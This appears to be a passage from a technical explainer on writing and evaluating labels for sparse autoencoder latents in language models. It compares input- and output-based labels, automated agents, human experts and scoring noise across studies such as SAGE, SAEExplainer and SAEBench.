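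Steering changes a model's output by artificially raising a latent's activation while the model writes. The user activates the latent regardless of the text, so a label's mistakes about which texts normally activate it matter much less than mistakes about the latent's effect on the output.

A circuit diagram traces how information passes between latents to produce an answer, so its labels have to describe both when each latent fires and what effect it has. They also have to distinguish the latents from one another, so three boxes shouldn't all be marked "plural nouns". In a diagram of the first-letter task, "the word short" would correctly describe when latent 1085 fires, but the label also needs "supplies 'begins with S'" to explain why the latent affects the answer.

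### Labels for the effect on the output

Labels written from activating texts can be misleading for steering. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two descriptions together suggest trade wars and bidding wars, but someone who had only the first would not expect steering to produce text about war.

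They tried two ways of writing a label from the output. One computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

w = W × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the latent's decoder direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into token scores. An explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. This method requires only one matrix multiplication and no corpus. The other method amplifies the latent on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

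To test the labels, the researchers steered the model with the latent and with two random ones, using open-ended prompts such as "I think". A language model then read the label and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the activations that each layer passes to the next), the language model chose correctly 49.2 per cent of the time with labels from activating texts, 56.5 per cent with labels from token scores and 54.9 per cent with labels from amplification. Combining evidence from inputs and outputs gave better labels still.

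The combined labels also did better on a test of inputs, but a label that is too broad can still pass that test. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. If the first five are random snippets covered by "France or French", there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one activates the French-cities latent. That would be enough to pass if the other five are about football.

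The researchers compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 latents where both labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the latents. The output label was more abstract than the input label for 23 per cent. For another 23 per cent, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 per cent they had no clear connection.

An input label can be at the right level for finding texts but too narrow for steering when the output label is more abstract than the input label. If the French-cities latent made all words related to France more likely, a user who amplified it to get city names might also get words like "wine" and "cheese".

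Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their steering test as fairly noisy and say output labels are sensitive to how they prompt the explainer. Labels from token scores do worse in early layers. They also work only for latents whose effects show up in particular words, so they may not work for a latent that tracks a token's position in the text.

### When careful labels score badly

Breadth and output effects were the two most common problems in a study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked in a mentoring programme for alignment research in autumn 2025. They compared human labels with automatic labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, on the first 50 latents of a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

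A label had to account for most of the latent's activations in one or two short sentences, hold up against edge cases and weak activations, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 automatic labels (38 per cent) failed.

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow, which the authors call "sensitivity" | 7 | Long lists of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
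| Describes inputs where the output effect is the better description | 7 | A latent that anticipates a word related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for "temporal information in formal event announcements" |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |

Fifty latents are a small sample, so even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of labels at the wrong level could be anywhere from about 7 to 26 per cent.

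The researchers then built an agent, a language model that can use tools to investigate a latent. It could read examples from the whole activation range, write test texts, steer the model and score its own labels. In one case it investigated a latent that seemed to respond to "video". Sentences about music videos did not activate the latent, and the agent concluded that it responds to recorded evidence. The agent also corrected a label that described a latent as firing on the preposition "on", when it fires on nouns related to television. Each label cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so labelling a million latents this way would cost at least $390,000.

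Finally, human experts wrote labels using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the 27 latents that had all three kinds of label.

| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| Fuzzing | 58.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Embedding | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Average of the three | 67.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
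| Number of latents with the best average | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The agent and Delphi each won on 13 latents, so there is little reason to think either is better. The experts' shortfall is too large and too consistent to be explained by which 27 latents were sampled.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer, a language model, penalises qualifications. The scores for one latent strongly support this. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert added "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the latent, and that label scored 59 per cent.

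Taken literally, the fuller label covers every text that the shorter one does, so it can lose points only on texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but don't activate the latent. If half of the test texts didn't activate it, about 77 per cent of those would have to contain one of these phrases to lower the score that much. That is not believable, so the scorer must have misapplied the label.

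The embedding scores also suggest that many expert labels had the right subject. The experts scored within two points of the other methods on this test, which doesn't require a model to apply a rule. But embeddings are too coarse to show whether the details were right.

Another explanation is that many latents have no clean description. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the latents by how much of their total activation came from a single token. The best label for each latent scored 91.6 per cent on average for the five where one token supplied at least half, and 76.7 per cent for the five where no token supplied as much as a tenth. They see this as weak evidence that the dictionary limits the scores.

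Kim and colleagues provide some support from far more latents. Three experts used their system to sort 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B, and classed 43 to 46 per cent as having no coherent pattern. But each expert made a final judgement by hand on only about 100 latents, and put 18 to 24 per cent of those in this group. A classifier extended their judgements to the rest, and it was often wrong on a set of reference latents, so the true share could be much lower.

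Messy latents can explain why every method scores lower on some latents, but not why the experts score lower than the other methods. On the five latents dominated by one token, where a clean description should exist, the experts scored 70.0 per cent and the agent 91.6 per cent.

The experts' labels may also have been worse in some cases. One label, for grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 per cent on detection. An uninformative label would score about 50 per cent, so this one must have led the scorer to choose the wrong texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it did well in manual tests, but they also set the criteria by which they judge the human labels better.

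For the latent that predicts a word related to applications, the expert's label scored 55 per cent on detection and Delphi's scored 85.5 per cent. We can infer little from these scores about which label is better for steering, because detection measures how well a label identifies the texts that activate the latent, and the expert had described what comes next.

Misreading by the scorer best explains the gap on "so far", and probably much of the average gap. How much it contributes is uncertain because one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote the automatic labels and judged every label, and it may apply labels in its own style more accurately. Having people or a stronger model apply the same 27 sets of labels would help settle this.

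A labeller should test the short label separately from its qualifications. If "so far" scores 97.5 per cent and the longer version scores 59, the labeller can keep "so far" as the label and note "thus far" and "to date" beside it.

### Label writers that aim for the right breadth

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent similar to Parkhamchuk and Payne's that did much better. The agent starts from a latent's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a test text, measures the latent's activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another text. It can accept several explanations for a latent with several meanings.

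The main test, generative accuracy, is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the latent at least half as strongly as the strongest of the original ten examples. Han and colleagues tested ten latents from each of four layers in each of three models. Averaged over these 12 settings, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE's labels and 0.30 for labels from Neuronpedia's method. GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels. SAGE had a smaller gain in the correlation between simulated and real activations, which was 0.71, compared with 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

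The difference between the two gains is a reason for caution. Generative accuracy resembles label precision, so it penalises labels that are too broad but not those that are too narrow. For example, "Paris" would score very well as a label for the French-cities latent. SAGE uses the same kind of test to revise its labels, so we would expect the largest improvement on generative accuracy. But the small rise in the correlation suggests that the more specific labels didn't lose much recall.

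Some of SAGE's corrections are convincing. One latent in the model Qwen3-4B had been labelled as English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

He and colleagues use activations to train SAEExplainer, a model that writes labels. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia labels, given the latents' decoder directions. It then proposes several labels for each new latent, and another model writes texts from each label. A label's reward is the highest activation among its texts. Training favours the label with the highest reward over a plausible one with a lower reward. A second round repeats the process with the improved model.

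SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six combinations of model and layer. In the first of the two Gemma 2 9B layers, it reached 46.1 per cent, compared with 21.0 for the default Neuronpedia labels. Labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from activating texts reached 40.0, so a better explainer closes much of that gap.

He and colleagues also measured how often latents with very different decoder directions received similar labels. In a sample of 2,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 15.9 per cent with Neuronpedia labels and 3.7 per cent with their own. Labels like theirs are more useful to someone who needs to tell latents apart in a search or a circuit.

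The reward still does little to stop a label from becoming too narrow. For example, SAEExplainer's label for the Dart latent from the first section mentions Dart and its core library, but also a file from the Flutter toolkit, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". The test text contains all of these, and it activated the latent at 135.5, well above the previous recorded maximum of 80.6. That doesn't show whether an ordinary Dart program without Flutter would also activate the latent, so a labeller should test one before keeping the details.

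In another case, GPT-5 labelled a latent as responding to third-person verbs that end in "-s", and SAEExplainer changed the label to film titles containing "Hates". SAEExplainer's test text, which listed three such titles, activated the latent strongly, but a sentence about an analyst who "checks" and "signs" did not. Testing "She hates Mondays" would show whether the latent also responds to "hates" outside film titles.

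*SAEVerbalizer* also writes labels from decoder directions, but it learns only by imitating Neuronpedia labels that pass a quality filter. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each label agreed with the Neuronpedia one. In the best setting, which used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, agreement was 52.3, 80.5 and 56.1 per cent on three sets of latents held out of training. The same model without training reached at most 2.5 per cent.

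Agreement measures whether a label is at the same level of generality as Neuronpedia's, which may not be the right level. For one latent, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". The most active token was always "forever", so the narrower label is probably better for strong activations, but a strict judge could mark it as a disagreement. Another latent peaks on the word "lively" in texts about debates, music and places. SAEVerbalizer's label, "lively atmosphere", is closer than Neuronpedia's "energetic social activities and atmospheres" but doesn't obviously include a lively debate.

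Both direction-based methods suit a first pass over a dictionary because they don't require collecting examples for each new latent. But two latents can share a decoder direction and never fire together. The direction alone gives no basis for labelling them differently, so the labeller still has to check which real texts each one fires on.

### How much of a score is noise

Scores also vary between runs on the same dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. The labelling test generates labels for 1,000 random latents, and a language model uses them to predict when the latents fire. On a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents, the average score on this test was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs.

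Someone comparing two dictionaries from one run each needs to know how large a difference must be. With a standard deviation σ estimated from five runs, Chanin uses the threshold

2.78 × √2 × σ

which is about 0.016 here. A smaller difference could easily be chance. This is quite precise for an average over 1,000 latents, but a labeller usually compares two labels for one latent.

Chanin also repeated the test on the same 1,000 latents each time, so that only the writing and judging of the labels varied. The standard deviation fell to 0.002. If the errors are independent between latents, a single latent's score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A label that scores 0.85 is therefore not clearly better than one that scores 0.80, but the gap between the two "so far" labels is much too large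 to be noise of this kind.

Repeated rewording makes the problem worse. In one run, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tried 45 new phrasings in a row and gained two percentage points, without investigating the latent further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. When scores are noisy, the highest of many is likely to be inflated even if all the labels are equally good, so the labeller should score the chosen label again on new texts.

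Van der Ben and colleagues used five independent draws of examples for each latent and four corpora, ranging from text like the autoencoder's training data to computer code. A labeller could run the same fuller check on a few important latents. If "French cities" scores higher than "France or French" in only three of the five draws, the score isn't enough to choose between them.

A score also needs a baseline, because latents that learned nothing can score close to 0.7, above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chanin replaced a dictionary's encoder with random weights, adjusted so that about as many latents fired as before. In a smaller test with 200 latents, labels for the dictionary with the random encoder scored 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the real dictionary.

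In the same test, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions so that each latent kept its firing pattern but had another latent's effect. The score stayed at 0.79, so a good detection score is no evidence that a label will be right for steering.

### A record for each latent

A short record, unlike a single phrase, can work equally well for searching, steering the model and reading circuits, because it keeps the label brief and puts the qualifications where each user can find them. The table shows a record for latent 5125 in layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B, based on tests by Han and colleagues.

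| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Short label | Locks in program code |
| Scope | Lock, RLock and Event in Python; mutex in C++; "synchronized" in Java-like code |
| Exceptions | No gaps reported within this scope |
| Activation range | Label based on the ten strongest examples; weaker activations not yet described |
| Dictionary | Gemma Scope, residual stream, about 16,000 latents |
| Label precision and recall | Not yet measured |
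| Negatives used | Everyday uses of "lock" and "unlock", and the name "Sherlock"; all stayed at baseline |
| Effect on the output | Not yet tested |

Neuronpedia's label for this latent is about multithreading synchronization and thread safety, especially locks. Multithreading means running several parts of a program at once, and locks stop them from interfering with one another. The everyday uses of "lock" rule out the label "the word lock", but they don't show which of the two technical labels is better. To compare those two, the labeller could test the latent on textbook prose about thread safety and on code that coordinates threads without a lock. If neither activates the latent, Neuronpedia's label is too broad.

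The blank entries matter as much as the others. A user who wants to count every activation, however weak, can see that nobody has checked the weak ones. Someone who wants to steer with the latent can see that its effect on the output is unknown.

When the labeller measures precision and recall, the record should give the counts as well as the proportions. If 18 of 20 texts that fit the label activate the latent, the measured precision is 0.90, but the true value could plausibly lie between 0.70 and 0.97. The record should also state where the texts came from, since precision may be much higher on texts that a language model wrote to fit the label than on ordinary text. Results on hard negatives belong in a separate entry because they don't estimate precision on a corpus.

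To measure recall, the labeller should take a random sample of activating texts from the activation range that the label is meant to describe. The labeller should also record the threshold, because recall can be 0.95 for activations above 5 and much lower over all activations.

A record can also ease the conflict between wording a label for search and wording it for selecting texts. If the search tool checks the scope as well as the short label, someone who types "mutex" will find latent 5125 without the labeller having to widen "locks in program code".
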